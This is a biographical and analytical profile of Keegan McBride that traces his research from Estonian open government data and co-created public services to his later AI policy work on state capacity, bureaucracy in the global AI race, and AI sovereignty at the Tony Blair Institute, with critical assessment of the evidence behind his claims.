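# Keegan McBride: career and ideas, from Estonian digital government to AI policy

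## Career: Tallinn, Berlin, Oxford and the Tony Blair Institute

Keegan McBride is an American researcher of digital government who now works on AI policy. By June 2026 he was Director for Science and Technology Policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the London policy organisation that the former British prime minister founded. Digital government means using digital technology to run public administration and deliver public services, and also the academic study of this. Estonians tend to call it e-government or e-governance.

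McBride learned the field in Estonia, where he took a master's degree in 2017 and a doctorate in 2020. He then worked at the Hertie School in Berlin and at the University of Oxford, and moved to the Tony Blair Institute in 2025. Over that time his work shifted from local subjects to international ones. In Tallinn he wrote code for an online map of the city's schools and car accidents. For 1 June 2026 he was listed as a guest speaker at Oxford. *Tech Geopolitics*, the announcement from his old department, the Oxford Internet Institute, describes an hour-long session on the rivalry between the United States and China and how other countries can respond.

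### Tallinn

McBride comes from Washington State, according to *Dr. Keegan McBride*, his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. According to *Keegan David Braun Mc Bride*, his entry in the Estonian research register (ETIS), he had worked as a backend integration engineer, connecting the parts of software systems that users never see, but his education was mostly in political science and public administration.

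Estonia was an obvious place to go for someone with that mixture of interests. According to Statecraft's *How to digitize the government*, Estonians file their taxes in minutes, can check whenever an official looks at their data, and never have to give the state the same information twice. Much of this depends on X-Road, software that lets separate agencies' databases exchange data. The country is known abroad for its digital services. One student writing for Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) had heard before moving to Estonia that it was "one of the most digital countries in the world". A researcher in Tallinn could use these services every day and question the people who ran them, as McBride did for his master's thesis. His six interviewees included employees of three ministries.

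McBride was working in Tallinn by 19 September 2016, when OpenGovIntelligence, an EU-funded research project, published his *Data driven public service creation, an Estonian example*. The project was running six pilots to find out how public bodies could work with outsiders to create new services from open government data (data they publish for anyone to use and reuse). McBride led the Estonian pilot, run jointly by the university and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. Before finishing his master's degree, he planned the pilot, met the interested parties, organised the workshops and wrote the first code.

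The pilot then became the case study in McBride's *Government as a Platform* (2017), the master's thesis he defended on 6 June. Robert Krimmer supervised it, with Maarja Toots as co-supervisor. His University of Oxford expert page, *Dr Keegan McBride*, lists the degree as an MSc in e-Governance Technologies and Services. He wrote the thesis in the Department of Software Science, but much of it concerns theories of public administration, and he thanked the programme in his acknowledgements for letting him do interdisciplinary research.

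For his doctorate, McBride moved to the Ragnar Nurkse Department of Innovation and Governance, in the same university's School of Business and Governance, where Tarmo Kalvet supervised him. His dissertation, *Open Government Data Co-Created Public Services* (2020), continues the subject of his master's thesis. He defended it on 9 June 2020, almost exactly three years after he defended the master's thesis.

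ETIS lists several jobs he held as a doctoral candidate. He was a junior research fellow in the Department of Software Science and managed GovAiLab, a laboratory in the School of Information Technologies. He was also chief technical consultant to the Estonian Open Government Data Portal and advised Statistics Estonia on data visualisation. The entry has no dates for these posts, but they must have begun before his defence in June 2020, since it was written before he finished his doctorate. At the time he was also working on a report about AI in government with the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. If that was the primer on AI in the public sector published in 2019, the entry dates from 2019 or earlier.

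McBride's consulting work is relevant to his research from these years. His 2018 publications include *Leader in e-Government, Laggard in Open Data*, a paper about Estonia. As a consultant to the national portal, he would have known its shortcomings better than most academics and had a professional interest in seeing them fixed.

In 2018 ERR News, the English-language service of Estonia's public broadcaster, interviewed McBride for *Researcher on Faroese e-Government and the Estonian experience*. They discussed how Estonian know-how might help the Faroe Islands, a self-governing territory of Denmark in the North Atlantic. The interviewer remarked that McBride came from neither Estonia nor the Faroes.

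### Berlin

After his doctorate, McBride moved to Berlin as a postdoctoral researcher at the Hertie School, a private university specialising in public policy and governance. He worked in its Centre for Digital Governance, which studies much the same questions as his department in Tallinn did.

The dates of this post are uncertain. It presumably began after the defence in June 2020, and by April 2023 McBride was appearing in public as a member of the Oxford Internet Institute. The Hertie School's news item about him, *Keegan McBride receives 30 under 30 award*, is undated. It concerns a list of thirty people under thirty in Ärileht Delfi, an Estonian business news outlet. The compilers chose McBride, then 28, for his research on digital government and his work with open government data in Estonia.

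In March 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, McBride published an article in the magazine *New Eastern Europe* headlined "Image of 'digital Baltics' cracks under weight of pandemic". Two weeks later, he talked to Stuart Garlick and Maris Hellrand about why Estonia's celebrated online services had not eased the crisis as people had hoped, in their podcast episode *What Happened to the Estonian e-State?* (2021). His media work for 2021 also includes a piece in the German newsletter *Tagesspiegel Background* on what was wrong in Estonia, the digital pioneer.

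### Oxford

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a University of Oxford department that studies the internet using social science methods. McBride had joined it by 4 April 2023, when he spoke on a panel about lessons from Kenya's digital identity systems, according to *Keegan McBride*, his page on OxTalks, the university's events calendar. He may well have started earlier.

At the Oxford Internet Institute, McBride was Departmental Research Lecturer in AI, Government, and Policy and course director of the MSc in Social Science of the Internet, according to his staff profile from that time, *Dr Keegan McBride*. On his personal website, *Dr. Keegan McBride*, he translated "lecturer" as "assistant professor", the nearest American rank.

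In spring 2025 the institute advertised for a departmental research lecturer, exactly McBride's title, and the advertisement gives a clearer idea of what the job involves. In *Departmental Research Lecturer Vacancy at Oxford Internet Institute*, the OII's director, Victoria Nash, sought someone to contribute to research on the responsible and effective use of AI in government decisions and public services, and to teach one or two graduate courses. The contract was full-time but temporary, at £48,235 to £57,255 a year, with applications due by 7 April 2025, according to *Oxford Internet Institute is hiring for Departmental Research Lecturer*, a notice on the website of EDRi, a European digital rights network. The vacancy may have been McBride's own post, and the timing would fit, but neither Nash nor EDRi mentioned him, so this is a guess.

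McBride's research at Oxford was part of the OII's Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the charity of the German businessman who owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarket chains, funded the programme under an agreement signed with the university in October 2021. The University of Oxford's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the gift as one of the largest single gifts to the institute since its creation in 2001. The gift also covered a second programme, on AI and work, and joint activities with the Heilbronn campus of the Technical University of Munich. It helped house an international AI hub in the Schwarzman Centre, Oxford's new humanities building, where McBride was due to speak in June 2026.

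The programme's official dates were October 2021 to October 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's (OII) *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy*. Its subject was how governments should respond to AI, which covered national AI laws, privacy, discrimination, misinformation, AI-guided weapons and how AI might improve public services. In June 2023 the OII chose Chris Russell, a specialist in computer vision, as its associate professor in the field (Russell, 2023, *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed*). McBride's background, by contrast, was in public administration. The project closest to his training, as the OII describes it, was about how AI systems affect the structure of a bureaucracy.

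His press commentary from this period was often about geopolitics. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the United States would dominate AI. McBride commented on that pledge in the *Financial Times* on 11 February, and on what the speech meant for British AI policy in *Politico* the next day. He commented again in the *Financial Times* on 20 April, in a story closer to his old field, about a Gulf state that expected AI to speed up its lawmaking by 70%.

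McBride turned towards great-power politics before he joined TBI, which may help to explain why TBI wanted him. The University of Oxford's expert page, whose most recent entries are from 2022, lists him for journalists as an authority on digital identity, internet voting, government reform, and digital well-being and happiness. His CNAS profile, written while he was still at Oxford, gives his interests as global digital infrastructure and the digital competition between the United States and China. In July 2023 his website was already advertising an article called "Regulation is Not Enough: A Blueprint for Winning the AI Race".

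### The Tony Blair Institute

The World Economic Forum's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes TBI as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, with technology as part of all three. Its staff write policy papers, as academics in the field do, and also work directly with governments. Two OII researchers had already helped write TBI's recommendations for a British AI bill, published in September 2024.

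McBride moved to the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) sometime in 2025. An undated speaker page for a trade conference, The AI Summit London's *Keegan McBride*, lists him as TBI's Senior Policy Advisor on Emerging Technology and a former Oxford lecturer. The programme for DLD Munich, a technology conference held from 15 to 17 January 2026, also listed him as a Senior Policy Advisor. The organisers' biography, DLD News' *Keegan McBride*, includes defence among his areas of work.

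His promotion to director probably came in the months after that. Jakob Mökander held the job on 25 March 2025, when he appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee as TBI's Director of Science and Technology Policy, according to the transcript, *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025). By 1 June 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute was introducing McBride as Director for Science and Technology Policy, which appears to be the same post. If the Munich organisers had his title right in January, he took over between then and the end of May. There has been no sign of a further change.

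The Oxford announcement also said that in the job McBride would draw on his academic research and his experience advising political leaders at TBI. One of his three questions was which strategies are realistic for middle powers, meaning countries that have a strong technology sector but cannot match the United States or China in building the most advanced AI models.

### Fellowships and out-of-date profiles

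McBride holds three fellowships alongside his job at TBI. He is an Adjunct Senior Fellow in National Security and Technology at CNAS, which works mainly on defence and foreign policy. He is also a Senior Fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning Washington think tank focused on technology. He has kept a connection with Berlin as a Fellow of the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance.

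An adjunct fellowship is more an affiliation than a job. The fellow normally earns a living elsewhere and writes articles or speaks at events under the think tank's name, sometimes for a fee. FAI's *Keegan McBride* describes him as "non-resident", meaning that he does not work from the think tank's offices. Readers may not learn who employs a fellow, because a byline can give only the affiliation. When McBride discussed open-source AI on a *Lawfare* podcast in August 2025, CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025) introduced him only as a CNAS adjunct senior fellow, without mentioning Oxford or TBI.

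In its listing *Keegan McBride*, the trade fair B2B Marketing Expo also billed him as a non-executive director of a company called Northell. The listing is undated and calls him an Oxford lecturer, so he may have given up the directorship since.

Several other biographies are also out of date. CNAS and FAI still list the Oxford lectureship on their profiles of him, as does the legal and security publication *Lawfare* in *Keegan McBride*. Oxford's directory of experts for journalists still lists him under both his old titles, in the University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'Open government data'*. The OII, which employed him, referred to the lectureship in the past tense when it announced his June talk. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Chris Russell*, the page for its AI and government programme, now lists him as the "former" course director.

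## Doctoral research: public services built on open data

Governments publish data hoping that somebody will put it to good use, but often nobody does. Both of McBride's Tallinn theses concern that problem. In the first, he asked how open government data can contribute to the co-creation of new public services, including how to design such a service and how the roles of officials and outsiders change when they build one. He co-wrote the papers from his doctoral years, mainly with his supervisors Tarmo Kalvet, Robert Krimmer and Maarja Toots.

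### Open government data and co-creation

Open government data is non-confidential data that a public body releases in a form that people can find, computers can read and anyone can use for free. A downloadable table of bus stops and their coordinates qualifies if its licence lets people reuse it, but a web page with a list of schools does not.

Co-creation means that outsiders take part in starting, designing, building and evaluating a public service. Consulting citizens gives them a much smaller role. McBride found that some Estonian agencies had begun asking future users what they needed, but that the cooperation often stopped there. In outsourcing, an agency decides what it wants and pays a contractor to supply it, whereas in co-creation an outsider can decide that the service should exist.

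The master's thesis connects the two ideas through "government as a platform", in which the government supplies data and other people build on it. One of McBride's examples was Hackcessible, a route planner for people with limited mobility in Seattle, where the city government had not offered anything like it. Hackcessible uses open data on pavements, kerb ramps and slopes.

Most of McBride's interviewees in Estonia thought of a public service as something a public agency carried out with public money, so they would not have counted Hackcessible. He preferred a 2013 European Commission definition, under which any service that creates public value counts, whoever provides it. He also argued that a government that publishes data becomes a participant in whatever others make from it, even if it never meant to. This makes part of his case true by definition, though it is harder to say what makes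 co-creation go well. If every useful app is a public service and publishing a table counts as taking part, then open data leads to co-creation as soon as anyone builds something useful with it.

### The COPS framework

The COPS framework is an attempt to answer that. The letters stand for "co-created OGD-driven public services", where OGD is open government data. In *Turning Open Government Data into Public Value*, McBride, Toots, Kalvet and Krimmer (2019) set out the full framework and tried it on five pilot projects. They credited Efthimios Tambouris, Eleni Panopoulou, Evangelos Kalampokis and Konstantinos Tarabanis with helping to develop earlier versions.

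The framework first covers the kind of service just described, then its context. The actors are public administrations, citizens, businesses and academics, and any of them may take the lead. They can face many barriers. Officials may see the cost of publishing data but no benefit, and some misread privacy law and publish nothing, to be safe. Some agencies earn money by selling their data, and procurement rules make it hard for a government to pay for risky experiments. Developers also need a central portal and, ideally, application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program fetch current data directly, without repeated manual downloads.

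Then comes the process, a cycle of four stages:

- **Co-initiation:** somebody notices an unmet need and finds data that might help.
- **Co-design:** users and developers work out what the service should do, for example in a workshop.
- **Co-implementation:** they build it together. Outsiders may write code, clean data or contribute data of their own.
- **Co-evaluation:** users report what is wrong, and the developers go back to the design.

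The cycle borrows from agile and lean development. Agile developers work in short rounds of planning, building, testing and releasing, rather than following one long plan as in a traditional project. Lean development, which McBride and his co-authors took from Eric Ries's book *The Lean Startup*, adds the idea of releasing a "minimum viable product", the smallest version that works, and learning from how people react to it. Both suit co-creation because developers can still change the specification in response to users' suggestions.

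The five pilots came from OpenGovIntelligence, the EU-funded project that McBride had joined as a master's student. Besides the Estonian one, they covered industrial pollution in Flanders, sea conditions around Ireland, business locations in Vilnius and job centres in Trafford, Greater Manchester. All five held design workshops and collected feedback. Outsiders helped substantially to build the services only in Estonia, Ireland and Britain, and these pilots also had the most engaged users. The Estonian and British teams each released an early version and kept revising it, and people tended to use their services more.

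This is encouraging but weak evidence. Every pilot sought users' input, so there was no ordinary service to compare them with, as McBride and his co-authors acknowledged. Keen users may also have been the reason outsiders helped build the services, rather than a result of that help. The pilots hardly tested the framework's boldest proposition, that even an individual citizen can take the lead. Government bodies started four of them, and the authors' own university led the fifth with EU funding.

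### Chicago's food inspections

McBride's main example of a finished service came from Chicago, where the health department has to inspect restaurants and other food businesses, generally twice a year. In 2014 it had 36 inspectors for more than 15,000 businesses. *Co-creating an Open Government Data Driven Public Service* (McBride, Gerli Aavik, Kalvet and Krimmer, 2018) examines the statistical model that the city uses to decide which businesses to inspect first.

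The model estimates the chance that an inspector will find at least one critical violation, meaning a fault likely to start or spread food poisoning. Its inputs are:

- the business's earlier violations, its age, its type and the time since its last inspection
- whether it has a licence for tobacco or alcohol
- burglaries and sanitation complaints nearby
- the average high temperature over three days
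- the inspector

A manager uses the model's results to send inspectors to the riskiest places first, which changes the order of the visits but not their number.

The city's technology department lacked a full data science team, so it went to the Civic Consulting Alliance, a local organisation that arranges free professional help for the city. The Alliance brought in data scientists from Allstate, an insurance company that let staff spend up to a tenth of their working time on such projects. The data scientists knew the city's open data portal had plenty of inspection records, and picked food safety from a list of possible subjects. Their first version failed because they misunderstood one variable. For the second, the health department drew up a list of technical terms, and an employee there who knew data analysis explained the inspection process to the developers.

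From six interviews, McBride and his co-authors identified six factors that seemed to matter:

1. External funding, in this case a $1 million grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies on condition that the software be open source.
2. Motivated participants.
3. Leaders willing to try something new, above all Tom Schenk, the city's chief data officer, and Gerrin Butler, its director of food protection.
4. Good communication between the technical and non-technical sides.
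5. An open data portal that already worked.
6. Agile development, at least in spirit, since the team did not follow the formal method.

Interviewees called the combination a "perfect storm". The phrase appears in the full title of the longer journal version, *How does open government data driven co-creation occur?* (2019), which Toots also co-wrote.

The list of six factors is sensible, but it comes from one project that went well. Five of the six interviewees had worked on that project or in the department that used it. The sixth was from Montgomery County, Maryland, which hired a company to adapt Chicago's code and then stopped the trial for political reasons. A proper comparison with that failure might have shown which of the factors a city doesn't need.

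Citizens played a small part. The best example in the paper is one person who proposed an improvement to the published code in February 2017, which Schenk promised to adopt if the results held up. Otherwise the project was a collaboration between a city, an insurer and a consultancy.

The city tested the model on inspections from September and October 2014, comparing the actual order of visits with the order the model would have produced. Inspectors made 1,637 visits and found 258 businesses with critical violations, 141 of them in the first month. With the model, they would have found 178 in the first month, according to Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015). They would have found violations about seven and a half days sooner on average, by the city's own account in *Food Inspection Forecasting*.

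McBride and his co-authors took this as convincing evidence of public value. The first independent analysis of the model, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), is much more sceptical. The seven days come from a simulation, which assumes that a kitchen with a violation on one day would have had it on any other day of the test. If the model caught problems early, inspections prompted by complaints should have found no more violations than before. They found more after 2015, as did routine inspections. The analysts concluded that it was unclear whether the model had found violations earlier.

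They also found that the most influential input was the inspector who had made the previous visit. One group of inspectors had found critical violations on 41% of their visits and another on 2%, so a restaurant could move up the list just because of who had inspected it last. This makes Chicago an awkward showcase for open data, because the city released the inspectors' identities only as six anonymised groups, and outsiders could not have looked up the model's most influential input in full.

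### The Estonian pilot

In Tallinn, McBride had much less to work with. The pilot was meant to help people choose where to live by showing information on crime, schools, transport and prices for any address. Estonia's national portal listed 58 datasets, many of them just links to web pages. McBride searched for others and wrote to agencies. The crime figures took seven weeks to arrive. The property register came as a file of more than 300 megabytes, with the Estonian letters missing and the word for "garage" spelled in half a dozen ways. The data on car accidents became one of the main features of the first version, although it had no open licence and so was not open data by his own definition.

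In September 2016 he held a workshop for seven public agencies and two companies. The participants decided that the first users should be foreign students and foreign IT specialists moving to Tallinn, and wrote down what these users would want. The workshop was useful, but officials and company staff were speaking for the users. A month later, at a weekend programming contest, McBride's team and developers from the software company Nortal took 48 hours to build a working service that rated addresses.

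The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications was supposed to develop the actual service, but resistance inside the ministry was so strong that the university took over. The first version, from March 2017, had fewer than 200 lines of code.

McBride concluded that beliefs about who may provide a public service had held the pilot back, along with the shortage of data. His interviewees were happy for officials to ask citizens for their opinions, but apparently didn't think citizens should help create a service. In *Open Government Data Driven Co-creation*, McBride, Toots, Kalvet and Krimmer (2018) likewise concluded from the pilot that users can become collaborators rather than mere customers only if everyone involved comes to see their roles differently.

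McBride took the university's role as proof that a body outside government can lead. It can, but the government did less because the university led. The public bodies supplied data and attended a workshop, which is less than the partnership the framework describes.

Exploratory case studies like these are a reasonable way to begin on a new subject. They can show how co-creation happens and suggest what to look for elsewhere, but not how often it succeeds, which would require counting all the attempts, including the apps that nobody used and the projects that ended after the first meeting. McBride and his co-authors said their sample was too small and unrepresentative for statistical conclusions. In *Co-creation of public service innovation using open data and social media* (2020), Jalonen and Helo, who were outside the group, judged the approach promising but not yet fully implemented.

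### Estonia's open data record

It is odd that McBride had such trouble finding data in Estonia. Margetts and Naumann (2017), in a paper also called *Government as a Platform*, thought that Estonia had probably come closer to that ideal than any other country. Yet in 2018 Estonia ranked 27th in the European Union's annual comparison of open data, and that summer its portal had 89 datasets.

McBride, Toots, Kalvet and Krimmer used documents, a survey and interviews in their 2018 paper to examine why Estonia led in e-government but lagged in open data. Much of the reason was X-Road, the data exchange system described earlier, according to the summary by Rajamäe-Soosaar and Nikiforova (2024) in *Exploring Estonia's Open Government Data Development as a Journey towards Excellence*. Agencies and private organisations could already get agencies' data through X-Road, so policymakers saw little point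 in a public portal. Taavi Kotka, then the government's chief information officer, granted that open data was important but called putting it on portals "so last century", the American news site MeriTalk reported. Agencies could upload data if they wished but were under no pressure to do so, according to *World top elusive for Estonian e-brain* in the Estonian daily Postimees.

Kotka had a point about the government's own services, but X-Road is for organisations that have arranged to exchange data. It is not much help to an outsider with an idea for a service, who needs the whole dataset without having to ask permission. McBride, for example, waited seven weeks for crime figures.

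In 2018 the ministry hired Open Knowledge Estonia, a non-profit, to improve matters. *Systemic change, open data ecosystem performance improvements, and empirical insights from Estonia* (McBride, Olesk, Kütt and Shysh, 2020) describes the attempt as action research, in which researchers try to change something and study what happens. By May 2020 the portal had 582 datasets, and more users and applications than before. Estonia had also climbed to 14th in the European ranking, or 13th by Rajamäe-Soosaar and Nikiforova's count.

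McBride was also a technical consultant to the national portal, so he was judging the progress of something he had helped to improve. That is normal in action research, but it makes outside evidence more valuable. The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because its compilers changed their method in 2019, the year of Estonia's first jump. That change did not affect the number of datasets, but the number shows only that agencies published more, not that anyone benefited.

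The improvement has lasted. Rajamäe-Soosaar and Nikiforova found that Estonia rose to fifth place in 2020 and was fourth in 2023, and that the portal had 1,807 datasets by January 2024. They credit mainly a better portal and changes in the law. However, the new portal opened in 2021 and the legal changes took effect at the end of that year, so neither can explain the rise to fifth. The timing suggests that the earlier campaign helped.

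The European ranking depends on answers from national officials, who have an interest in a high score. But Estonia also scored well above average in the 2025 open data index of the OECD (2026), published in *Digital Government Outlook 2026*. It scored 0.76, the same as in 2023, against an average of 0.53. Its weakest area was government support for reusing the data, where it scored 0.67 against an average of 0.40.

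Local government is much further behind. In January 2024 only 12 of Estonia's 79 municipalities had any datasets on the national portal, and Tallinn and Tartu accounted for 136 of the 162. Anyone building McBride's housing site for the rest of the country would still get very little data from most local councils.

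## AI and the capacity of the state

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. Two governments can pass the same law on free school meals, but one may fail to feed the children because the money gets lost in a ministry. McBride's work on AI rests on the claim that a technology is worth much to a country only if its government can use it. He had seen a small example in Tallinn, where resistance inside a ministry held back his housing service.

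### A guide for civil servants

In 2019, while he was managing GovAiLab in Tallinn, McBride helped write *Hello, World* (Berryhill, Heang and colleagues, 2019), an introduction to AI for civil servants. It is named after the first program that people traditionally write when they learn to code. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation published it after ten months of research and a public consultation that drew about 1,500 comments, according to *Report Launch*, a post by Berryhill, Heang and colleagues. Much of it explains how machine learning works, partly so that officials could deal competently with companies trying to sell them the technology.

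The authors expected that within a few years AI could free nearly a third of public servants' time for more valuable work, though they did not predict that governments would achieve this. They also hoped AI would improve decisions and speed up services, and gave examples already in use. Canada was using AI to identify risky air cargo, and Latvia had a virtual assistant, UNA, that answered customers' questions at any hour.

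Most of the obstacles they named were administrative. Governments lacked good data, technical staff, suitable computers and money for experiments. Slow recruitment and procurement made it hard to bring in outside skills, and urgent daily work left little time for anything new. Officials could also choose AI for a problem that didn't need it. The British start-up Accurx set out to improve antibiotic prescriptions with machine learning, then found a better business in text messages that got more patients to attend appointments.

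Parts of the guide are out of date. In 2019 it described all AI as "narrow", meaning built for particular tasks, and said that every project started with data. A ministry can now try a general-purpose model without first assembling data to train one. The administrative obstacles have changed less. In 2026 McBride and his colleagues at TBI were still urging governments to train officials, pay technical staff competitively and change how they buy software.

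### Structure and resilience

*Untangling Agile Government*, a 2022 paper by McBride, Kupi and Bryson, argued that government needs structure as well as agility. It questioned the common proposal to speed up government by making all of it "agile", like a software company. If a tax office set tax rates the way developers release apps, publishing an unfinished version and fixing it a week later, it would soon face lawsuits. McBride had previously recommended agile development for individual public services.

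His next large project on the subject, *Government Resilience in the Digital Age* (Raieste, Rebane et al., 2024), examined how a state could keep its services going through a pandemic, a natural disaster or a war. McBride wrote it with Andres Raieste of the software company Nortal, Andri Rebane of the Estonian IT Centre and Madis Tapupere, chief technology officer at Estonia's economics ministry. As evidence of the need for resilience, they noted that nearly 30% of European governments had to postpone elections during the COVID-19 pandemic.

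McBride proposed separating a state's digital infrastructure from its territory. According to TechNative's *Government Resilience in the Digital Age*, he called for cloud-based "digital embassies" so that a government's systems could keep running outside its borders. He said a state that followed these recommendations could run its critical services even if it lost its land, temporarily or for longer. This is a practical concern for Estonia, which borders Russia.

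But a government that moves its systems abroad comes to rely on the host country and the cloud provider. Raieste and McBride knew about this problem. *Keynote Address*, the Tallinn Digital Summit's notice for their talk, mentions small nations' fear of relying too much on foreign proprietary technology. Nortal, which published the report, also does business with the public sector, so it has an interest in governments spending more on digital systems.

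### Bureaucracy and the AI race

Discussions of which country will lead in AI usually focus on computing power, energy, talent and capital. McBride (2025) added bureaucracy to these factors in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, an essay for Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

He starts from the point that a state needs capable officials to get the other ingredients and to deal with the results. A country that wants to double its electricity generation for data centres needs officials who can plan the work and see it through. If AI then disrupts the economy, officials have to manage that too.

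He supports this with history. Bureaucracies have helped states raise larger armies, supply them and look after growing populations, and McBride argues that they have lasted for centuries because "they work". But lasting for centuries doesn't prove that a bureaucracy works well. A tax office can survive that long because people have to pay it, whether or not it is any good. His earliest example, China's Qin dynasty, had a formidable bureaucracy but collapsed after about fifteen years.

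McBride next claims that AI will make bureaucracy more necessary because it will make societies more complex. He believes this will be true even if companies develop artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. Such a system might add to the complexity, but it might also do much of the work that governments now need officials to do.

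Finally, he argues that governments which rebuild themselves around AI will make better decisions faster, including in defence, and will then export their systems and standards. Here he has more evidence, from four competitors:

| | AI development | Digital government | Influence abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads the field | No clear vision for AI in the bureaucracy | Supplies models and some hardware |
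| China | Second, with most of the leading open-source models | Very effective, with high public support | Exports smart-city technology |
| European Union | No competitive AI champions of its own | Many of the world's leading examples | Other countries adopt its regulations |
| India | No model champions, but much technical talent | Digital services for the whole population | Developing countries adopt systems based on its technology |

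The spread of EU rules, known as the Brussels effect, and India's exports show that a country can influence how others govern without having the best technology companies. McBride had already co-written a paper on transnational digital governance in 2022. But the table also shows a limit to his argument, since the European Union would be ahead of the United States if good bureaucracy produced leadership in AI.

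The obvious objection is that private companies build and spread AI. McBride accepts that American companies created current AI and will probably keep their lead. A law firm can start using a chatbot without a ministry's permission, and an American company can sell its model to a foreign government whether or not officials in Washington use it well. Governments do control some of what the companies need, such as planning permission, power grids and export licences. Even in these areas, a government may help as much by interfering less as by administering well.

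So McBride's claim is strongest for what governments do themselves, in public services, defence and infrastructure. It could be tested there by comparing what Estonian and German ministries do with AI. Both countries can buy the same American models, so the comparison would show how much the quality of the administration matters. McBride's essay doesn't make such a comparison.

McBride ends with three possible futures. In one, the United States and the European Union pool their strengths and export a shared system. In another, the United States keeps its best models to itself, and Europe and India, perhaps with China, offer the world cheaper open-source alternatives. In the third, neither the United States nor Europe invests properly, and China builds most of the world's digital governments. McBride expects that this world would be closer to authoritarian values but "highly effective and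 efficient".

### What AI sovereignty means

If most countries cannot build the best AI, they have to get it from someone else. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses how to do this without giving up control of national decisions. McBride wrote it with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander, according to the institute's press release, *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026).

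The five authors define AI sovereignty as agency and choice, whereas many governments understand it as owning the technology. Under the authors' definition, a state is sovereign if it can make deliberate decisions about how AI is used and governed, in line with its own goals. It can therefore rent nearly all its AI and still be sovereign, provided it has chosen the arrangement and could change it.

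They think full control is out of reach for three reasons. First, it costs too much. The chips for a single new data centre for Elon Musk's xAI will probably cost more than $6 billion. Second, a few countries have most of the existing capacity, with about 75% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Only 32 countries have any data centres built specifically for AI. Third, even the leading countries depend on foreign suppliers, since Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips.

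The authors therefore advise governments to choose between three approaches for each part of an AI system, from electricity and chips to models, applications and rules:

- **Control:** the state owns a system or has legal command over it, because the system is too important to leave to others.
- **Steer:** the state influences systems it doesn't own, through regulation, purchasing and technical standards.
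- **Depend:** the state relies on foreign suppliers. It can bargain for joint development or a transfer of technology, or it can accept a finished product that it has little ability to change or inspect.

They therefore advise most governments to give up on training the most advanced models and build enough computing capacity at home to run trained ones, so that hospitals and border posts keep working if foreign access fails. Governments should negotiate multi-year agreements with guaranteed computing power, stable prices, audit rights and a promise not to cut off the service. Neighbouring countries can bargain together. Governments can adapt smaller models to their own languages, and should insist on software that lets them change supplier.

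All of this requires state capacity, the subject on which the report comes closest to McBride's earlier work. A ministry that cannot judge an AI system has to rely on the seller's account of what it does. The report calls for basic AI training throughout the civil service, including for senior leaders, and technical careers that pay well enough to keep specialists in government.

### Kenya's bargain

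Kenya is the report's example of a country with few resources that bargained well. It has little computing power, an uneven electricity supply and hardly any AI models of its own, but it has geothermal energy. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya. The plan included a data centre running on geothermal power and a new cloud region for East Africa.

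The report describes Kenya as dependent on foreign companies for computing power and the most advanced models. Kenya steers these companies through its data protection law and public purchasing rules, and offers energy in return. The report expects it to begin with access, build its own skills and later gain influence.

This is a sensible plan for a country in Kenya's position, but the paper treats it as a success before the later stages have happened. An announced investment doesn't show that Kenya could refuse a price rise or make Microsoft submit to an audit. The paper itself warns that steering can become symbolic if a government cannot enforce its rules.

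The other five case studies, on Japan, the United Arab Emirates, France, India and Brazil, are also favourable. None of the case studies shows a country that chose badly, so it is hard to tell what would count as losing sovereignty, other than doing nothing or trying to do everything. The definition is so broad that "AI sovereignty" comes close to meaning "a good AI strategy".

### Europe

McBride takes much the same position on Europe in an early 2026 DLD interview, *Europe Has All It Needs to Become a Digital Superpower*. He says that no country can do everything itself, and that trying would raise costs and create new risks. He argues that Europe should decide where it really needs control and "ruthlessly prioritize" its strengths. His examples of these strengths are ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, and German precision optics. He expects European manufacturing to matter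 more as AI moves into robots.

McBride is more hopeful here than in the Perry World House essay, where he called the European Union entirely dependent on the United States for most of its technology needs. The two views are compatible, because the Americans also need ASML, which gives Europe something to bargain with. But Europe is still far from being a superpower, and he says it has to want to become one. Where its countries cannot agree, he would let smaller groups of them go ahead.

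He also thinks that working digital services make people trust their governments, and cites Scandinavia and the Baltic states as examples. But the causation may be reversed. Scandinavians trusted their governments long before they could deal with them online, and that trust probably made it easier to introduce services like digital identity. During his years in Berlin, he found the paper-based bureaucracy "incredibly frustrating", which is evidence that bad services annoy people but weaker evidence that good ones build trust.

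### Can a state audit what it rents?

The main argument against this kind of managed dependence is that a customer has too little power over its supplier. Turobov (2025) argues in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that a government which can use AI only on one company's terms has merely "rented access". If an AI system helps decide who gets welfare payments, officials need to check it for errors and bias. They cannot do this properly without seeing the model, its training data and how it reaches decisions, which the company may refuse to show them.

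Turobov also points out that American export controls, sanctions and cloud contracts make it possible to cut off foreign customers. This is a serious problem for the TBI report's advice, because a supplier's promise never to interrupt its service is worth little if its own government orders it to stop. In *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, adds that Britain's agreements with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Nvidia are not binding.

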